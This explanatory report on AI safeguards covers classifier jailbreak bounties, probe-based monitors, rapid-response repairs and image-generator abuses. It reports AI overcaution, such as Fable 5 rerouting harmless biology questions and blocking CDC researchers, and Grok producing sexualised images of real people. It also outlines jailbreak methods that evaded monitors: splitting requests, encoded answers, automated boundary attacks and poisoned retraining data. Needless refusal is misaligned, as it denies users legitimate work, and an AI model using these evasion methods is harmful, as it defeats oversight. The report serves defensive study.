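Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal one, which required parts of an answer to be supplied in advance. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the first prizes only on the third day, so the early resistance may partly reflect a lack of incentive.

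Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated users who repeatedly set them off. Both points are fair, but the successful methods included role play and encoded text, which people had been using against chatbots since 2023. The classifiers had made those methods much harder to use successfully, but they still sometimes worked.

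### What got past the first generation

Anthropic later gave government testers access to the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a basic weakness that the company redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one technique. The testers had unprotected versions of the models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer to find them.

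Cunningham and colleagues trace the main failures to the use of two separate classifiers, one that checked only the request and another that checked only the answer. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. These attacks usually made the answers worse, but how much worse varied widely.

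The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, each alongside the request. An innocent-looking substitute for a chemical's name is easier to recognise when the classifier can also read the message that introduced it.

In a new bounty programme with eight questions, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious weaknesses per thousand queries as the older design. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. But the exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computing, because a larger model now processed every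 answer.

### Checking cheaply first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which determines whether to block it. A false alarm by the small classifier usually uses some extra computing but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the developer can make the small classifier very sensitive.

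If the small classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the large one costs *c*₂, and the small one passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the tested system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. With *c*₂, the large classifier's compute, set at 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of that average, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

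### A probe on the model's internal state

The protected model already produces a cheaper signal. As it processes each token, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues write the estimated probability of harm at token *t* as

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*).

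Here, *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the first generation. The sum inside the brackets is the probe's score, *z*ₜ. For Google's Gemma 3, the researchers calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

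A single token can produce a high score by accident. In training, the researchers therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen in the window score −2. The first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9 per cent, but the average score is −1.4, which gives about 20 per cent. If all sixteen tokens score 2, the probability is 88 per cent, so steady evidence counts for more than an isolated spike. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

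Training the probe raises another problem. Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent throughout the opening. The researchers instead give each token a weight in training:

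*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / (the sum of e^(*z̄*) over all tokens in the exchange).

A token with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange receives a large weight, so it is heavily penalized in training. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

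On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the attack success rate with the probe was about 1.4 per cent, lower than with the smaller classifier and nearly as low as with the larger one. But the attackers had written those prompts against other defences, so the test did not measure how well the probe would resist attacks designed to beat it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block anything on its own.

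The final system uses the probe to check everything and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. The theoretical limit on external filters does not apply to the probe, because it reads the model's internal state, but that does not establish whether determined attackers can fool it in practice.

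### The results of the second generation

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the first generation. All four covered CBRN weapons.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Per thousand queries | Computing, compared with the first generation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
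| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing power. The final system needs about one fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and about one twenty-ninth as much as the first generation. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that cost, the safeguard can run on every conversation, and the company has little financial reason to switch it off.

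The evidence on false positives is also encouraging, but one of Anthropic's comparisons overstates the improvement. The company says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The earlier figure came from a small sample and a system that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, the fall is about a third. The last step, adding a probe to the cascade, saved computing but slightly increased refusals.

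Researchers measured the 0.05 per cent rate, or one query in 2,000, over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran in the background without blocking anyone. Some of the queries counted in that rate may have been harmful. The rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic chose much stricter settings for Claude Fable 5, and in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

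The fall in serious weaknesses is less certain than it looks in the table, because testers found so few. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Testers found 8 in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. That is stronger evidence that the redesign helped, but it doesn't establish which of the three is the most resistant.

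Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, although Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. Participants in the 2025 public challenge needed about 3,700 hours in total, more than twice as many, to find a universal jailbreak. The conditions were different, but 1,736 hours of testing is not enough to conclude that the final system has none.

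### Attacks from outside the bounty

The bounty programmes also made the two-stage cascade look more secure than it was. Bounty hunters reported no universal jailbreak for it, and according to the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, no attack on the system got answers to all eight questions comparable to those of an unprotected model. But in a footnote to the full paper, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks. These experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so the cascade was still a real obstacle.

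In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack had got past both Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that reads requests to GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Hours of human testing therefore don't show how long a classifier can withstand automated attacks.

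A good classifier can also fail because of faults in the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues report that such faults created effective jailbreaks during development, as the 128-token fault had in the first bounty programme. They recommend regularly testing the complete system with human attackers, because a developer who relies only on automated tests may produce a classifier that performs well on those tests but not on much else.

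### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google also run a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but they use the first check differently from Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a system that takes more compute examines it. Anthropic's first check looks for signs of harm rather than a particular subject.

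A subject filter doesn't consider the user's intentions, so it should be harder to fool with a false story about them. But it can still miss a request that hides its subject, and it will send most of a biologist's ordinary questions for a second check. OpenAI lists a conversation monitor among GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Google describes its approach in more technical detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The study covers only requests, so it does not test whether a probe could catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

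| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Biology | Cyberattacks |
| First check | Probe looks for harm in the request and answer | Classifier looks for the subject | Probe looks for harm in the request |
| Passed to the second check | Anything above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic | Content about biology | Cases where the probe is uncertain |
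| Final decision | Probe and classifier combined | More expensive system | Probe in clear cases, language model in the rest |

Google's main difficulty was with long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage. For example, if 50 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.98, which looks harmless. One of Google's new designs therefore keeps only the highest scores. Another averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which protects against isolated high scores and keeps a long harmless text from hiding a short harmful one.

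Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe can therefore flag a request without a second check, which saves computing but leaves its mistakes outside the middle range uncorrected. In Google's tests, the cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty around the error rates was wide.

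Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible. Their probes were built for a different model and subject from Anthropic's, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that internal signals are much harder to manipulate. The researchers suggest combining probes with measures directed at users, such as acting against people who repeatedly try to get past the safeguards.

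## What do developers do after a bypass is found, and what does it cost other users?

A safeguard that resists every known technique can still fail against a new one, so developers plan for repairs. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer decides how urgent it is, reproduces it, trains a classifier on examples, and tests the new version before releasing it. The repair makes the technique harder to reuse, but it can also make the chatbot stricter with other users.

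### How developers learn of a jailbreak

In 2024, OpenAI told Amadon, the hacker who had obtained a bomb recipe, that safety problems of this kind were not a good fit for its bug bounty program. Anthropic now invites security researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, and in June 2026 it said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Government testers and participants in its paid bounty programs have also found jailbreaks for it to fix.

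These channels depend on people who want the company to know about a jailbreak. To catch jailbreaks by anyone else, the company has to spot them in its own traffic. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that a developer can do this by reviewing answers after sending them, since some checks are too slow or expensive to run while the user waits. They expect monitoring to help most if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to attackers'. An attacker who keeps a new method private and rarely uses it would be harder to spot.

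### From a report to a new classifier

Not every reported bypass needs a fix. For example, Anthropic does not treat a prompt that gets Claude to reveal its standing instructions as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those instructions anyway. It plans to use its severity scale to decide how quickly to act on other reports. In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to begin adding temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

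To reproduce a jailbreak, the developer needs to know what the user typed and which version of the model answered. Outsiders don't always supply this information. Anthropic had to ask the GAO for more detail about its test, and the government's order against Fable 5 did not describe the technique that prompted it. Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because it obtained the Amazon report and reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

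The developer then collects or generates more examples of the jailbreak, adds harmless requests for contrast, and retrains the classifier. The retest should measure how often the new version blocks the technique and how many harmless requests it stops. Anthropic has promised that when it builds safeguards after significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government so officials can test them independently.

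Fable 5 was offline while Anthropic trained the new classifier, so nobody could use the Amazon technique on it during that time. Usually a chatbot stays in service while its developer fixes a bypass, and anyone who knows the bypass can keep using it until the fix is in place.

### How far a repair carries over

A fix is of little use if a small change to the prompt defeats it. Peng and colleagues tested for this weakness with six attack strategies, including encoded requests and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden subject. They let a defence learn from a few successful examples of each strategy, then attacked it with new harmful requests, using either the same strategy or an altered version, such as a different encoding. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each protected by a classifier that read the user's requests.

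A single example is very little to train on, so the researchers had another language model write imitations of it for other harmful subjects, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They trained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary messages. With one real example of each strategy, the classifier cut the average success rate by 99.6 per cent for the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent for the altered ones.

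Both reductions are large, but the difference between them matters to an attacker who can keep trying. The table applies each reduction to a hypothetical technique that worked half the time before the repair, with attempts treated as independent.

| | Before the repair | Same technique after it | Altered technique after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 50% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| At least one success in 50 attempts | almost 100% | 10% | 80% |

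The imitations provided much of the benefit. Attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average without them, and about 1.3 per cent of the time when the researchers used the full number. Filters that search for telltale text patterns also worked well against the original strategies, but were much worse than the retrained classifier at stopping altered ones.

A later study, *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), tested a repair that needs no retraining, in which a system shows the model examples of harmful requests with safe responses. A fixed set of examples that stopped common attacks often failed against a new one, but adding a few examples of the new attack lowered its success rate. The two studies suggest that a repair also works fairly well against close variants of a known technique, but that a developer may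 have to see a new technique before being able to block it.

Peng and colleagues prepared their altered attacks in advance, so their experiment did not test attackers who study the repaired system and adapt. They warn that attackers who understand the repair process may exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that attackers can corrupt the examples used for retraining, which could make a classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Repairs also come too late if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm. They are more useful when an attacker needs help over many exchanges, which OpenAI expects in biology.

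In the experiment, the retrained classifier blocked hardly any more harmless messages than before. This may partly be because its training data included ordinary messages from the same collection as the test messages. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 more clearly increased false positives. Few ordinary users send encoded text, so a classifier can block it without affecting many of them, but by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique closely resembled ordinary debugging.

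### Where to set the threshold

A developer sets the size of the safety margin by choosing the classifier score at which blocking begins. A lower threshold gives a larger margin. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests about biology, 100 of them from people who want to make a weapon. The figures below are invented to show how this choice works.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmless |
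|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 | 86% |
| Medium | 95 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Low, with a large safety margin | 99 | 50,000 | 99.8% |

Most of the blocked requests are harmless at every threshold, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Each stricter threshold also blocks more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stops. Lowering the threshold from medium to low stops four more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones.

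Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the harm from answering a dangerous request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a request has probability *p* of being dangerous, answering it costs *pH* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

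If answering a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being dangerous. For a weapon that could kill millions of people, *H* might be far larger. Nobody can measure it precisely, so the developer has to use judgement.

A large margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a dangerous request scores 90 out of 100 and a disguise lowers its score to 70, the request gets through a threshold of 80 but is still blocked at a threshold of 50. At the lower threshold, the same disguise helps only with requests that would have scored between 50 and 70, which are much less likely to be dangerous. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be of this minor kind.

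### What the margin cost biologists

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the biology classifiers to block almost every biology question and send it to a weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. The restriction was awkward because Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the system would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

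On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced these handovers by about 85 per cent in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users should now have far less trouble asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

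A developer can reduce false positives by making a classifier more accurate or by raising its threshold. Raising the threshold also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says that it improved the classifier's ability to separate harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. It has not published the share of harmful requests that each version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 per cent came from greater accuracy and how much from a higher threshold.

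Professional biologists gained much less from the update. Fable 5 still handed off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later in August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus models for now.

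The restrictions may also have slowed an urgent public-health investigation. Digital Trends, summarising the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that Claude's safeguards interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, which rodents can pass to people. Digital Trends does not name the Claude model or say how much the problem delayed the researchers. An average rate of false positives can be misleading in such cases, because a classifier that blocks one request in 2,000 across all traffic may still block most of the questions that a virologist needs to ask.

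Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity users have since seen 60 per cent fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it is still not allowed to develop ways to exploit them.

Safeguards now seem to hinder some scientific work only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the model of that name with Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These scores are averages across many kinds of research, so they do not measure how much the safeguards hinder someone who works on dangerous viruses.

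### Weaker models, closed accounts and the police

Handing a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, makes false positives less damaging because the user still gets an answer. A student whose biology question triggers the classifier gets a slightly worse reply instead of a refusal, and an attacker is limited to what the weaker model can and will provide.

The arrangement is safe only while the substitute is weaker in the relevant field, and models improve quickly. In Anthropic's test of protein design, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6 per cent, close to Mythos 5.2 (85.1 per cent) and above Mythos 5.1 (79.1 per cent). A company that routinely moved its handovers to the latest Opus model could therefore give blocked users about as much ability as it had recently reserved for approved users, in which case the substitute would need strong safeguards of its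 own.

Closing an account punishes the user more than blocking a request does, so the company needs better evidence. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless biology questions, a student who asks 200 of them has about a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. A company that banned people after a single flag would lose many innocent customers. This is a good reason for OpenAI's practice of waiting until an account reaches a risk threshold, even though waiting gives an attacker more attempts.

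Whether companies should tell the police is harder to judge, and US law generally leaves that decision to them. If they forwarded every flagged conversation, the police would receive mostly harmless ones, and researchers and novelists might face questions about their work. OpenAI reports only imminent and credible threats, which avoids many false accusations, but under this rule it did not report the attacker in Canada before the attack.

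### Trusted access for biologists and cyber defenders

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals trusted access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that permit more biology. The company developed its programme for Mythos-class biology with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

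OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who had enrolled in OpenAI's programme, describes Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program as similar.

Biology and security testing call for different checks. A biologist usually has an employer, a laboratory and a research record that a company can verify, but the cases in Anthropic's misuse report show that a scientist at a real institute may still have a worrying purpose. A security tester may work alone and needs permission from the owner of each system, so checking the tester's identity once does not establish that the owners of later targets have agreed to the test. A mistaken approval is also likely to do more harm in biology, which may explain why Anthropic involved the government in that programme.

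Anthropic has to rely more on monitoring approved users because it blocks fewer of their requests. By default, it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. This is a problem for hospitals and companies with confidential data, so Anthropic is developing a system that monitors records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data may keep that agreement. If criminals took over one of those accounts, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did with a customer's key, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to review.

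### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

All these measures are voluntary, and the leaderboard results show that companies apply them unevenly. FAR.AI released a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same day as those results. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, version 1.0 lists popular jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that an advanced model should withstand. FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that at least one developer already uses, so a model that falls short is open to attacks that competitors have learned to stop. A model that passes may still have serious weaknesses. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need the closest testing.

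FAR.AI concludes that weak security is now "a choice, not a limit of technology". Its results partly support this. The random search found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry, explosives and cybersecurity, but none in biology, where both companies had announced extra safeguards in 2025. The companies can apparently build stronger defences for subjects they prioritise. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks.

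A company that leaves out a defence its competitors use is probably most worried about false positives. Customers whose legitimate requests are blocked complain or leave, while people protected from an attack never know that the safeguard helped them. A company with looser filters may also attract its competitors' frustrated users. Finding skilled staff is another obstacle. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Computing costs are a weaker excuse than they were, since Anthropic's latest published design adds only about 1 per cent.

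The Minimal Standard could reduce that advantage by holding every developer to the same level. But as FAR.AI describes it, the standard concerns only which attacks a model withstands, so a chatbot that refused every question would meet it. A limit on the share of harmless requests a system may block, measured separately for groups such as biologists and programmers, would stop companies from meeting the standard by blocking too many of those users' harmless requests.

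## Do image and video generators fail in the same way?

ChatGPT and Grok also make pictures, and their developers try to stop people from using them for sexual images of real people, fake news footage and other abuse. Many of the safeguards resemble those for text, and users have got past some of them. Unlike a bomb recipe, which does no damage until somebody follows it, a sexual picture of a real person harms that person as soon as someone shares it.

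### The layers of a generator

An image generator learns to produce pictures that match written requests by training on a huge number of pictures with descriptions. Many can also alter a photograph the user uploads. Safeguards start with the training data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company uses safety classifiers to reduce the amount of explicit and other harmful material its image models learn from. A model trained on few pictures of a certain kind should be worse at making them, though it may still produce them by combining things it learned from separate, harmless pictures.

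A developer can also remove a learned concept from a finished model by training it further, so that a particular name or type of scene no longer produces the matching picture. OpenAI doesn't list this method among the safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.5, which relies mainly on checks around the model. A language model first checks whether the request breaks the rules. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, examines the text and any uploaded picture, and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

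Two more layers matter far more for pictures than for text. Likeness rules limit what users can make with a real person's face, body or voice. Marks of origin help other people recognise a picture as AI-made. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to each file using C2PA, an industry standard, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The watermark is a useful backup because it is part of the picture, while copying or converting a file can remove its attached record.

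| Layer | What it does | Counterpart in chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps harmful pictures out of the training material | Filtering of dangerous text |
| Removal of learned concepts | Makes a trained model worse at depicting one kind of thing | Refusal training, loosely |
| Check on the request | Blocks harmful wording and uploads | Refusals and classifiers on requests |
| Check on the result | Blocks a harmful picture or clip before the user sees it | Classifiers on answers |
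| Likeness rules | Limit depictions of real people or require their consent | No close counterpart |
| Marks of origin | Identify a picture as AI-made | Little use against weapons or hacking |

### Celebrity images and Microsoft's Designer

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* dates the incident to 24 January and says the images were viewed over 45 million times before they came down. The technology site 404 Media traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make pictures of celebrities. Microsoft said it had investigated and could not confirm that the images on X came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

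Microsoft strengthened Designer anyway, a response that SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) dates to 29 January. The headline of 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* implies that people had found a way round Designer's safeguards, which makes this the closest of the three cases to a jailbreak. Explicit pictures of a world-famous singer are easy to recognise, so if Designer did produce them, its check on finished pictures was either missing or too weak.

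The fix seems to have worked at first. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reports users' complaints that requests for several celebrities now produced only generic women. Complaints from people who had been misusing the tool are fairly good evidence of a change, but they came too soon to show whether it lasted.

Microsoft's image generator also had other faults. In December 2023, Jones, a Microsoft engineer who tested the generator in his spare time, reported that it could produce violent and sexual images. He asked Microsoft to withdraw it, but the company did not. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator*, he then wrote to US senators and later to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, after which Microsoft made further changes. Jones had found these problems before the January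 repair, so they don't show that the repair failed, but they do suggest that it was narrow.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok's failure two years later was much larger, and many users didn't need a trick. People on X can ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and the account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

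Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images for the New York Times and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65 per cent, or just over three million overall, were sexualised, but it included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

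CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. CCDH is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when the estimates appeared. But the newspaper's separate estimate is also in the millions, so there is little doubt about the scale.

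The safeguard against this use was therefore missing or very weak. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post by the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent fixing. But the post is not a technical explanation, and the company has not published one showing which check failed.

On 8 January, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but payment does not show that the person in a photograph has consented. On 14 January, the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most such requests but still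 fulfilled some requests for slightly less revealing clothes. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app or website.

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine of the agency's reporters tested what Grok would still produce. They gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, stating that the people in them had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images* (Irish Examiner), which carries the agency's findings, gives these counts.

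| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The drop between the two batches is small enough that it could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. When it didn't produce a suitable picture, it often returned an error message, a picture of somebody else or nothing, so some of the failures may not have been refusals.

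The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined all of them. Grok's developer could evidently have done much better with methods its competitors already had. FAR.AI's leaderboard supports a similar conclusion about Grok's text safeguards, though its testers had to use jailbreaks to expose the weaknesses, while the reporters stated the problem openly in their requests.

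The later situation is less clear. In an October 2026 statement, Ofcom, the British media regulator, said that SpaceXAI had restricted the separate Grok service so that users could not generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Ofcom, this happened at about the time it opened its investigation of X in January. If the restriction was already in place when Reuters ran its second batch, it did not work well or did not apply everywhere. Ofcom said it would continue to monitor the restrictions, and it had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

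### Sora 2 and the problem of consent

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes realistic video with sound, on 30 September 2025. The company recognised before the launch that people might use the model to imitate others without permission or to mislead viewers. Under the initial rules in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not make videos of public figures from written requests or upload videos of their own. The system was also supposed to block videos of other real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo, which let them control how others used their likeness.

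Misinformation was harder to deal with. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and that classifiers can't easily detect it. A realistic video of a flooded street could be used in a film or posted as news with a false caption, and nothing in the video itself would distinguish the two uses. OpenAI relied partly on marks of origin, but these only help viewers who see them or use software that checks for them.

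OpenAI later changed both the likeness rules and the visible marks. *Launching Sora responsibly* promised a visible watermark on every video at launch. *Creating with Sora safely* promised visible moving watermarks on "many outputs"; Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates it to 23 March 2026. By then users could also make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that those people had consented. SecurityBrief UK reports that these videos faced stricter moderation than those made through cameo and always carried a watermark when shared.

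These rules allowed more creative uses, but they also made OpenAI more dependent on users telling the truth. A user who falsely declares consent is like the criminal who told Claude that his intrusions were authorised security tests. The user doesn't have to defeat a classifier, because the system can't check whether the person depicted consented. Sora's safeguards were weak by design for likeness and largely missing for misleading captions.

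OpenAI made Sora unavailable on 26 April 2026, about five weeks after it published the note, so there was little time to see whether the newer arrangement worked. The company's launch tests don't show this either, because they measured how well the filters recognised forbidden videos, not how often people in the app used someone's likeness without permission.

### How well the filters performed in tests

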